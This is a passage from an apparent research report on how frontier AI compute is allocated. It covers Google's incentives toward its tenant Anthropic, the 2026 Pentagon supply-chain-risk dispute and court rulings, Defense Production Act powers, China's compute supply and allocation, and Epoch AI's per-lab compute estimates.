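Google could take chips from its own products before taking any from its tenants, though. By the estimates above, Search, advertising and its other products use about 22% of its compute, nearly half as much as DeepMind and its models. Moving those chips would not break any contracts with compute customers. Meta could almost double its lab's compute by doing the same. Either company would lose advertising revenue and annoy its users, but might accept that for a few months.

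Signed contracts would partly protect the tenants. Google has promised Anthropic capacity until 2033. It could break that promise and pay compensation, which might seem small compared with the value of winning, and a court case could easily outlast the takeoff. But customers with hundreds of billions of dollars of orders would learn that Google breaks its commitments when compute matters most, and that would cost Google a lot of money if the takeoff then stalled.

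Google's ability to withhold compute may depend more on who physically controls the chips than on the contract. Google operates the chips in its own data centres, so it could cut off a customer before any contract dispute was settled. It couldn't do that as easily with the TPUs that Anthropic leases from investment companies and runs in other firms' buildings. By selling TPUs as hardware and guaranteeing other companies' rents, Google is giving up some of its ability to withhold compute.

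Google's stake in Anthropic also weakens the case for cutting it off, though perhaps not by much. Google's gain from renting out a chip for an hour is roughly:

rent + Google's share of Anthropic × (value of the hour to Anthropic − rent)

Suppose Google owns 10% of Anthropic and can rent it a chip for $4.50 an hour. An hour on the chip is worth $20 to Anthropic and $5 to DeepMind. Google gains $6.05 by renting it out, which is the $4.50 rent plus 10% of Anthropic's $15.50 surplus, so it rents out the chip. Without the stake, it would gain only $4.50 and would keep the chip for DeepMind. Now suppose a takeoff makes the hour worth ten times as much to both labs. At the old rent, Google gains $24.05 by renting to Anthropic, but DeepMind could make $50 with the chip, so Google wants it back.

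Anthropic could still keep the chip by paying more. Any rent above about $33 an hour would leave Google better off than giving the chip to DeepMind, and Anthropic would still profit at any rent below $200, which is what the hour is worth to it. But Anthropic would have difficulty finding the money. If every supplier raised its price that much, its third-quarter compute bill would have been about $73 billion, more than four times its revenue. It would have to borrow against future earnings or pay in shares, and lenders might not decide quickly enough.

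The sum also leaves out the damage a stronger Anthropic could do to the rest of Google's business. And the stake gives Google little control over Anthropic. If Google's leaders thought the winner of the AI race would hold great power, they would much rather win it than receive a tenth of a rival's profits.

Whether an owner rents out its compute therefore depends largely on how good its own lab is. In the example, Anthropic can outbid DeepMind because it gets four times as much from the same chip. SpaceX's rental of Colossus 1 fits this pattern, and so would sales by Meta. For Google the gap is probably much smaller. Gemini 4 Argon had three times as much use in its first 72 hours as Gemini 3 did, a record for Google, although some observers had thought in early 2026 that the company was losing confidence in DeepMind.

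Even a strong lab may benefit less from each additional chip. A lab has only so many people to design experiments, and Pichai thinks some scarcity is good for researchers because it pushes them to find more efficient methods. A takeoff would loosen the limit on staff, since AI systems would design the experiments and could use far more chips. Owners with weaker labs, such as SpaceX and Meta, would then be the most likely to keep selling compute. Google, which owns more AI compute than any other company, would have the strongest reason to stop.

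## What the US government has done and could do to steer compute

An owner such as Google can refuse to rent chips to a rival lab, and a government can forbid the rental or order that the chips go to someone else. In February 2026 the US defense secretary announced a ban that, read literally, would have cut Anthropic off from its largest suppliers. Anthropic signed most of its big compute contracts in the following months.

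### How the dispute began

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of it. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes two threats he made there. One was to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security under a label Congress created with foreign saboteurs in mind. The other was to treat the company as essential and use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing military supplies, to make it provide Claude without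 restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and about an hour later Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Selling compute is a commercial activity, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that several of Anthropic's suppliers, including Amazon and Microsoft, also supply the military. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, called the ban "the equivalent of the death penalty for Claude" in a post reported by Defense One (2026).

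### What the designation forbids

The formal letters, dated 3 March, were much narrower than Hegseth's post. They relied on two laws:

- **Section 3252 of the defence code** lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons.
- **The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act** covers more kinds of technology. Contractors must check whether they have used the supplier's products in their government work, report any use within three business days and explain within ten how they will fix it. The letter to Anthropic applied this only to Pentagon purchases.

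The law firm Mayer Brown advised contractors in *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) that the rules under Section 3252 left them free to do other business with Anthropic. Amodei took the same view in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

Both designations restrict what the military and its contractors buy from Anthropic. Amazon may have to keep Claude out of a system it builds for the Pentagon, but it can still rent Anthropic the chips that Claude runs on, because Anthropic is the buyer in that deal.

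Amazon, Google and Microsoft quickly told customers that Claude would remain available outside defence work, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*. That promise covered selling Claude, not renting chips to Anthropic, but the companies could hardly have made it if they had thought Hegseth's wider ban was binding. Fortune (2026) reported that Lockheed Martin, which buys AI models but doesn't supply Anthropic's compute, said it would look to other providers.

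On paper, the ban covered sales of compute for 27 days, until Judge Rita Lin suspended it on 26 March. No large supplier is known to have stopped serving Anthropic in that time. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute supported the ban, but they refused to agree to an order blocking it.

Lin noted that the Pentagon could enforce such a ban quietly by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. This pressure might work on a small supplier that depends on the military. It is weaker against Amazon, because Anthropic must pay Amazon an average of $11 billion a year, while the Pentagon cloud contract that Amazon shares with Google, Microsoft and Oracle is worth up to $9 billion in total. Amazon has other federal contracts, but dropping Anthropic would still have been very expensive.

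### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Lin struck down the Section 3252 designation, blocked agencies from carrying out Trump's order and ruled Hegseth's wider ban unlawful. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. She wrote that the law concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had openly argued over contract terms. Neither side disputed that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it.

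The government weakened its own case when a Pentagon official who had just called Anthropic an unacceptable threat told Amodei on 4 March that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government would probably appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation, and rejected the claim of retaliation. The two courts disagree about the government's motives, but both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that government lawyers had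 made that point to the appeals court three weeks earlier.

Anthropic then asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

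The remaining designation could still affect Anthropic's compute by reducing the revenue that pays for it. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns. The remaining designation is narrower than those measures, so the loss should be smaller.

### Compute grew during the dispute

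| 2026 | Government and courts | Anthropic's compute |
|---|---|---|
| February | Trump and Hegseth announce their bans | |
| March | Pentagon issues both designations; Lin suspends the measures before her | Hosting contract with Google |
| April | Appeals court refuses to suspend the other designation | Further TPU deal with Google and Broadcom; ten-year contract with Amazon |
| May | Appeals court hears the case | Colossus 1 rental from SpaceX |
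| June | Pentagon reaffirms its designation | Chip lease of about $35 billion; larger SpaceX deal |
| August and September | Lin rules for Anthropic; appeals court rules for the Pentagon | SpaceX ceiling reaches $84.5 billion in a draft filing |
| October | Anthropic asks for a rehearing | $63 billion chip lease; SpaceX ceiling reaches $120.5 billion |

*US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reports the June decision to keep the designation. SpaceX became one of Anthropic's most important suppliers even though it launches satellites for the military.

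The dates show that a designation limited to military purchases did not stop the leading cloud companies, chip makers and lenders from backing Anthropic, but not that suppliers would have defied an enforceable ban on selling it compute. Anthropic signed all the deals in the table after Lin suspended Hegseth's order, except possibly the Google contract in March. Its access to compute depended on its suppliers' commercial interests and on a court willing to act within weeks.

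### Policies that enlarge the supply

Other federal policies affect how much compute American companies can get, without naming a lab that should receive it.

Since October 2022, US export controls have required American companies to get a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. In late 2023, Nvidia reported that China and other countries affected by the newest restrictions had provided about 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. Two years later, Chinese companies owned about 5% of the world's AI compute. The difference is only a rough guide to how many chips the controls diverted elsewhere, because American companies also increased their spending much faster and Chinese companies rent some compute abroad.

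The controls work because few companies can make these chips. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures this concentration with an index that adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Cloud computing scores 1,410, about the same as a market of seven equal companies. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, because one company does about 90% of it. Akimitsu argues that the danger at such a bottleneck is losing the supply altogether, since a higher price for one input barely changes the cost of the finished product. Export controls cut off a Chinese buyer's legal supply of the chip, even if the buyer offers more.

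The Trump administration has loosened export controls while trying to protect American buyers. When it made it possible to sell Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026, it required exporters to certify that American customers had enough supply. It also limited sales to China to half the volume sold in the United States. A stronger proposal, the GAIN AI Act, would have given American customers first refusal on advanced chips. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law.

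A July 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they start using it. Deducting $10 billion of chips this way cuts that year's federal tax bill by up to $2.1 billion. The ordinary schedule would save $420 million in the first year and spread the rest over the next five. The total deduction is the same, but the company gets the money sooner and can spend it on more chips. This mainly helps profitable owners such as Google and Amazon. OpenAI loses money and rents its chips, so it benefits only if its suppliers pass on some of the savings.

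**Land, permits and power.** In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for large data centres and make federal land available for them. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked the federal energy regulator to write rules for connecting large electricity users to the grid more quickly.

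These measures probably matter less than they seem to, at least for the compute already on its way. None of the seven Stargate sites that Epoch AI tracked in April 2026 is at any of those four locations. The federal government also has little control over zoning, which is mostly local, or over state land such as the disputed parcels at Project Jupiter.

Trump announced Stargate at the White House and promised to use emergency declarations to help build it, but private companies had to supply the money. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might backstop loans for AI chips. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout, and that the country had at least five major frontier labs, so if one failed, others would take its place.

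The government's purchases are too small to steer much compute either. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million (Fortune, 2026). That is about 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

### What the Defense Production Act would allow

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. It gives the president two powers that could steer compute.

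A **priority order** moves a defence order to the front of the queue. It works like this:

1. An authorised agency, such as the Pentagon, signs a contract that carries a priority rating.
2. The contractor attaches the same rating to the orders it needs from its own suppliers.
3. Those suppliers must normally accept the orders and fill them before any unrated work.
4. Customers who lose their place can't win damages for delays that result from obeying the order.

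Suppose the Pentagon gave OpenAI a rated contract for a military AI system that needed 300,000 H100e, and OpenAI ordered the capacity from a cloud company with 100,000 H100e free. The cloud company would have to take the other 200,000 from its unrated customers, which might include another lab.

An **allocation** divides up a supply directly. The government could tell every cloud company to reserve 30% of its capacity for defence work, or limit how much compute anyone could use for consumer chatbots. Allocation could pool far more compute than priority orders, which cover only what a particular defence contract needs.

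The Defense Production Act's protection from damages would make a large difference to the cloud market. If Google cut off Anthropic to obey a valid priority order, and not to help DeepMind, Google would have a strong defence against a claim for damages. During the Vietnam War, the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas delivered dozens of jets late to Eastern Air Lines because it had put military work first. In 1976 a federal appeals court held that the Act could excuse those delays, even where officials had asked for priority informally.

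The Pentagon uses priority ratings routinely. The government uses its allocation power much less often, though it did so in April 2020 to keep scarce masks and gloves in the country. As far as is publicly known, the government has never used either power to move AI compute to a lab. Hegseth's threat in February was about the terms on which the military could use Claude.

The Biden administration did use the Act for AI, but only to collect information. An October 2023 order required companies to report very large training runs and computing clusters. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, saw such reporting as a first step towards requiring government approval for access to large numbers of chips. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

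### Would the Act cover cloud services?

The Defense Production Act probably lets the government require cloud companies to fill its orders for computing power first, at least for genuine defence work. The Act covers services and facilities as well as materials, and defines them broadly. A company can refuse one of these "rated orders" if it is for something the company doesn't supply, so Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold the Pentagon a version of Claude without its two restrictions on use. A cloud company would have more trouble with that argument, because it sells plain computing power every day.

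The legal basis for allocation is less certain. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. This limit refers to materials. If it doesn't apply to services, the president may have more freedom to allocate cloud capacity than chips, which seems an odd result for Congress to have intended.

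The purpose of an order could also be a problem. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, but a general-purpose model that mostly serves businesses and consumers has a much weaker connection to defence than a weapons contract does. The government could more easily justify an order if it said it needed the model to stop cyberattacks than if it simply wanted one company to win.

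The government also could not use the Act to take over a data centre, because the Act's power to seize property expired in 1953, a year after the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. The maximum criminal fine for disobeying an order is $10,000, which is small for a cloud company, although executives could also face up to a year in prison.

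The Anthropic rulings give conflicting evidence of how closely judges would check such an order. Lin looked past the government's stated reasons to its motives, and might do the same if officials moved compute away from a lab they had publicly attacked. The appeals court deferred much more to the Pentagon. When it refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the supply of AI in wartime. A government that called a takeoff an emergency would make the same argument.

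### A market the state permits, or one it has shaped?

One view is that the government permits the compute market but does not direct it. Amazon, SpaceX and the lenders chose to deal with Anthropic while the Pentagon was calling it a security risk, and no official told Oracle to build for OpenAI. A government that directed compute would probably not have let so much of it go to a company it was fighting in court.

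The other view is that the government has set the market's size and borders. Export controls exclude some of the buyers who would have bid most for American chips, and tax rules make it cheaper to buy them quickly. Labs then compete for a larger supply than they would have in an open world market. Belfield proposes that the state go much further, through a US-led project with allied governments and companies that would start with a pilot, grow in stages and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Companies would join partly because they needed access to the chips.

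Government policy strongly affects how much compute the United States has, and contracts mostly determine which lab gets it. If export controls gave every American buyer 20% more chips, the largest project would grow by 20% but its share of the national total would stay the same. Hegseth's ban, by contrast, would have changed the shares directly. Capacity that Amazon and Google had reserved for Anthropic would have gone to their own labs or to other customers, and OpenAI would have been an obvious bidder.

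## How China allocates scarce compute

The Chinese government has more direct ways to steer computing power than the US government does. It owns the country's big telecom companies, plans where data centres should go and decides which foreign chips may enter the country. But China has far less computing power, and its leading labs mostly get theirs as American labs do, by buying or renting it.

### How much there is

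Chinese companies owned about 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100e. That estimate covers chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of compute during the year, at least by rated chip performance, because official exports of Nvidia's H20 had stopped.

The newsletter ChinaTalk tried to count everything Chinese companies can use, including smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrived at about 2.8 million H100e:

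| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

The last two rows are very uncertain. Epoch AI puts smuggled compute higher, at 660,000 H100e. For rental abroad, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) found reports of about 670,000 H100e, but calculated that up to 9 million were available for anyone to rent.

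A second ChinaTalk article also reached 2.8 million, by estimating how much computing Chinese chatbots, recommender systems and training runs require. The agreement adds only limited support for the figure, because the second estimate depends on an assumption that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. Assuming 10% would have given 5.6 million, and assuming 30% would have given 1.9 million.

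The government publishes its own total, which the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported as 1.88 million petaflops of "intelligent computing capacity" in March 2026, measured at 16-bit precision. An H100 supplies just under one petaflop at that precision, so the total equals about 1.9 million H100s. That is close to ChinaTalk's count of 1.8 million H100e inside China, although the two counts use different methods.

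### Who holds it

Nobody has published a reliable breakdown of these chips by owner. The best substitute is the survey of data centres in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which found more than 24 gigawatts of capacity in China. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, occupies about a fifth of that capacity and rents nearly all of it. The state telecom companies own a third. Many of these data centres hold ordinary servers, so the shares are only a rough guide to who has AI chips.

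ByteDance also rents most of its computing power, 60% to 70% according to TMTPost's *算力告急，腾讯、阿里、字节、DeepSeek密集出招*, but an industry expert quoted there expects the company to invest about 450 billion yuan ($67 billion) in 2026. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* estimates AI investment by China's main technology and telecom companies at 932 billion yuan this year, less than a fifth of the American level. If both figures cover the same kind of spending, ByteDance accounts for nearly half of the Chinese total.

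Alibaba designs some of its own chips, runs a large cloud business and has better access to foreign data centres than Tencent. Tencent invested less as 2025 went on because it couldn't get enough chips. In late 2026 it was reportedly closing loss-making businesses to free up money for chips. Its president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company could neither rent nor build enough compute, so the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer.

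### How independent labs get theirs

DeepSeek, backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, can pay for its own clusters. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, found that the company was hiring data-centre staff in Inner Mongolia. China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and its competitor Zhipu are building data centres with large numbers of Huawei chips. In September 2026 DeepSeek also published a full set of software tools for Huawei's chips, to match those it had already released for Nvidia's.

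Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, depends more on others. According to TMTPost, neither Moonshot nor Zhipu can afford to build a 10,000-chip cluster alone. Startups like these can rent cloud compute from their competitors Alibaba and ByteDance, much as Anthropic rents from Google. Wu and colleagues found that Moonshot was hiring people to buy cloud capacity and combine it with the company's own data centres.

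Renting didn't give Moonshot enough compute. In July 2026, it stopped accepting new subscribers because demand for its Kimi K3 model exceeded its compute capacity, as Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*. Anthropic ended a similar shortage by renting a rival's entire data centre within weeks. No Chinese company is known to have had a spare cluster of that size.

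In November Bloomberg saw documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers inside China with Nvidia B300 chips, which US rules ban from sale there. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover only 256 chips. If a leading lab did resort to renting so few banned chips, advanced chips must be very hard to get in China.

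### Data centres that stood idle

Local governments built much of the capacity that China's labs are not using. Beijing had endorsed building "moderately ahead" of demand, and cities offered subsidies to attract projects. Companies and officials announced more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024 and finished at least 150 of them by the end of 2024, according to TechSpot.

The new data centres then attracted few tenants. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* cites local reports that up to 80% of the new capacity was unused in early 2025. That summer, BTW Media's *China reins in data centre boom with national cloud platform* put utilisation at many centres at 20% to 30%. Neither figure comes from a national measurement, and the second covers a much wider group of data centres, including many not meant for AI.

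Much of the surplus was in central and western China, far from most customers, and the chips often didn't suit what AI companies wanted to run.

Some of this capacity is probably now in use, because demand for AI rose steeply in 2026. Everlyn and colleagues report that developers now fill new AI data centres very fast, although vacancy across the market is still high. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, July 2026) described lower-grade capacity that was still underused because of incompatible software and poor scheduling. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, told a conference in November that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time" (Yicai Global, *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*). Nobody seems to have counted how many of the idle sites are now in use.

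Officials have become more cautious about new data centres. In July 2026, Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* described unconfirmed guidance limiting the kinds that local governments may build.

### A national network for spare capacity

The Chinese government mainly plans to deal with the idle centres by connecting them and reselling their unused capacity. In May 2025 the industry ministry published a plan for a national computing network, with common standards due by 2026 (CGTN's *China unveils plan for unified computing power network* (2025)). The ministry is also working with the three state telecom companies on a cloud service to sell the unused capacity. The service should be complete in 2028.

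By March 2026 a national "monitoring and dispatch" platform had connected about 72% of the official compute total. The published figures don't show how much work the platform moves, or whether its operators can reassign a chip that ByteDance is using. A connected site may do little more than regularly report how busy it is.

Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* reports that distance causes delays and that Nvidia's and Huawei's chips need different software. Both problems matter less for small, separate jobs, and the latest plans are aimed at small firms. China Services Info's *China explores token banks for SMEs* describes "computing power banks", where a company could deposit idle capacity and withdraw the same amount later.

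### Vouchers

City governments also subsidise rental. By 2024 at least 17 of them had promised computing vouchers, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000 each, partly because the technology giants were taking so much of the compute available for training (OODA Loop).

In one of the better-documented schemes, Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan ($84 million) in July 2025 for vouchers that cover up to 30% of a customer's compute rental costs (Shanghai government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025)). Other cities may be more generous, since Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* mentions subsidies of up to 80%.

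If every Shanghai voucher covered the full 30%, the scheme would support 2 billion yuan of rental, less than half a percent of what ByteDance reportedly invests in a year. A $200,000 voucher would rent seven H100s for a year at early September 2026 prices. Vouchers can keep a start-up going, but they spread compute among many small users and are far too small to fund a frontier project.

### Which chips companies may buy

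Import rules have a much larger effect. Chinese suppliers should deliver about 3.5 million AI chips in 2026, while customers want more than 5 million. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have filled part of the gap with Nvidia workstation chips, which US rules still allow. Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than two million of the next model, but China Money Network reports that Chinese regulators are now questioning whether buyers need them. Import licences for Nvidia's chips have also been slow to arrive. *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*, from Tom's Hardware, suggests this may be because officials want to leave room for domestic suppliers.

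These rules leave Chinese labs with less compute now, in the hope that China will make better chips later. The policy is partly working, at least for Huawei, which the investment firm Bernstein expects to take more than half of China's AI chip market in 2026, while Nvidia's share falls to about 8%. But Wu and colleagues think Chinese labs still rarely use domestic chips for the first and largest stage of training their biggest models.

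Import approvals would also let officials favour one lab over another. There is little public evidence of whom they have favoured, and none of a large transfer of chips to a single lab. Rhodium Group expects state investment to keep going mainly to chip makers rather than frontier labs.

### Renting abroad

Chinese companies have filled much of the remaining compute gap by using chips in other countries. This was generally legal until November 2026 because US controls applied to shipping chips to China but not to using chips abroad over the internet.

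ByteDance was the main tenant of a data centre that opened in Johor, Malaysia, in 2022, and in 2026 it planned to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in the country through a company called Aolani Cloud. Tencent agreed to rent about 100,000 advanced chips from Oracle in Southeast Asia for a reported $7 billion over five years. *华为芯片接连突破，国产模型四处找货* (监正, 2026) also describes Moonshot getting Nvidia's newest chips through Southeast Asian intermediaries, and Zhipu sharing its revenue with foreign clouds in return for capacity.

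The Tencent price works out to $1.60 per chip-hour, a small fraction of what a B200 cost on the open market in late 2026. Either Tencent got excellent terms or the reported sum is incomplete.

Chinese labs can probably use foreign clusters for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubted this because of the delay over long distances. Only the chips need to be close together, so the engineers can be thousands of kilometres away. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have been training their latest language models in Southeast Asia.

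The US rule of 19 November 2026 tries to close this route. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains two new licence requirements:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that supplies "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China.
- They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company and the exporter reports the sale.

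Oracle could therefore still ship chips to Malaysia for its other customers, but would need a licence if the site supplied significant compute to Tencent. Data centres must also find out who their customers really are. The licence requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, which helps ByteDance in particular. This exemption may make the requirement hard to police, because chips that recommend TikTok videos can also train language models.

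Both requirements apply when chips are shipped or transferred, so they may have less effect on clusters that are already running. If Chinese companies lost all their foreign capacity, ChinaTalk's estimate of their compute would fall by more than a third.

### Does one Chinese project get a larger share?

ByteDance is the most likely to have China's largest project. If its share of China's 2.8 million H100e matched its one-fifth share of data-centre capacity, it would have about 560,000. Much of this would serve Douyin and TikTok. If half went to its AI lab, as Epoch AI estimates for Meta, the lab would have about 280,000 H100e, or a tenth of China's compute.

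This is a guess based on other guesses, and the true share could easily be half or twice as large. It is not evidence that China pools more than the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic together used about a fifth of the world's compute at the end of 2025. A Chinese project would have needed more than a third of the compute on ChinaTalk's list to match the roughly one million H100e that Anthropic had then.

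ByteDance seems to have gained its position through the market. Its large advertising revenue lets it outspend everyone else. State policy has mostly spread compute more widely. Local governments scattered data centres across the country, cities gave vouchers to small companies, and provinces subsidised their own favoured firms. US policy also spreads chips among companies, because licences to buy Nvidia's H200 reportedly cap each Chinese customer at 75,000.

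Market-driven pooling is also weaker in China because its labs have less money to bid for compute. They earn far less revenue than American labs, and Rhodium Group found that Chinese AI companies rely on share sales and bank loans and have not yet turned to bonds. Even the largest technology companies are financially stretched, with Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spending 16 billion yuan more than their operations brought in during the first half of 2026.

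The state could still do much more than it has. It controls a third of the country's data-centre capacity through the telecom companies, and in an emergency it could presumably order private owners to hand over chips. The supply of chips would limit such a project more than construction would, since developers in China routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in under a year. One large campus in Inner Mongolia, which may belong to ByteDance, has about 123,000 H100e (Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026)), an eighth of the compute at OpenAI's site in Abilene. Beijing could order many such sites to serve one lab, but it could not give that lab one cluster as large as Abilene's.

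## How much of American compute reaches the largest project

At the end of 2025, OpenAI was probably the largest AI project in the United States, with about 1.7 million H100e. That was 11% to 15% of the AI compute running worldwide, and between 11% and 20% of what American companies owned. The estimate of OpenAI's compute comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers the five American labs with the most compute.

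### How Epoch AI estimates each lab's compute

Labs rarely publish lists of their chips, so Epoch AI works from power, spending and data-centre records. OpenAI is the easiest case because it has disclosed its total power capacity: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts power into compute like this:

1. It takes the capacity OpenAI added each year, such as 1.3 gigawatts in 2025.
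2. It assumes that OpenAI's new chips matched the mix Nvidia had been selling about three months earlier, since OpenAI rented almost nothing but Nvidia chips.
3. It divides the power by what each type of chip needs, including its part of the server and network. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts and the newer GB200 about 2,090.
4. It converts the chips into H100e. A GB200 counts as about 2.5, so a megawatt supplies roughly 690 H100e with H100s and 1,210 with GB200s.

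By this method, OpenAI had about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Its power tripled each year, a ninefold increase over the two years, but its compute grew 17-fold because the newer chips do more computation per watt.

The main doubt is whether OpenAI's figures cover only computing equipment. Epoch AI thinks they probably do. If they also include cooling and other overheads, OpenAI had just over a million H100e at the end of 2025.

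OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025. At the prices of the time, that implies 1.64 million H100e by December, close to the separate estimate based on power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 0.51 million from spending and 0.38 million from power.

Epoch AI had to base its estimate for Anthropic on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI was promoting its own lead at the time, as the newsletter article *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes, so it had a motive to choose a low number. Epoch AI therefore allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It assumes that about half of this power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which supply about 23% less peak compute per watt than the rest of Anthropic's chips.

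The result, 1.19 million H100e, fits with Amazon's campus in Indiana, where Anthropic probably had access to about 470,000 H100e. It fits less well with Anthropic's cloud bill, which was only 42% of OpenAI's in 2025. With 42% of OpenAI's compute, Anthropic would have had about 0.73 million H100e. The difference may be because Anthropic paid less per chip or added most of its chips late in the year.

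For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Epoch AI counts the chips their parent companies own, subtracts those not yet installed and estimates each lab's share of the rest, which is about half for both. For SpaceXAI, the lab formerly called xAI, it mostly counts the chips in the company's data centres around Memphis.

| Lab | End of 2024 (million H100e) | End of 2025 (million H100e) | 90% range, end of 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
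|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 3.0× |

The central figures are medians. Epoch AI runs each calculation many times with different plausible inputs, and 90% of the results fall within the range. The ranges are widest for DeepMind and Meta because nobody outside those companies knows how they divide their chips. SpaceXAI has the narrowest range, but a more recent run of the model puts its median at 0.64 million. That run accounts for extra chips at Colossus 2 that may already have been running in December.

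OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is much smaller than the uncertainty in either lab's estimate. If the true figure for DeepMind is near the top of its range, DeepMind was the largest project.

The figure for OpenAI also leaves out the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them might raise the figure by up to 25%, but OpenAI didn't control them and couldn't have moved them to research, so they don't really belong in a measure of pooling. Epoch AI includes the equivalent chips for Anthropic because Anthropic pays for them. They made up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's total.

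### OpenAI's share of the American total

The American total is harder to estimate than OpenAI's compute. The world had about 12 million or 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025, depending on how long new chips take to install.

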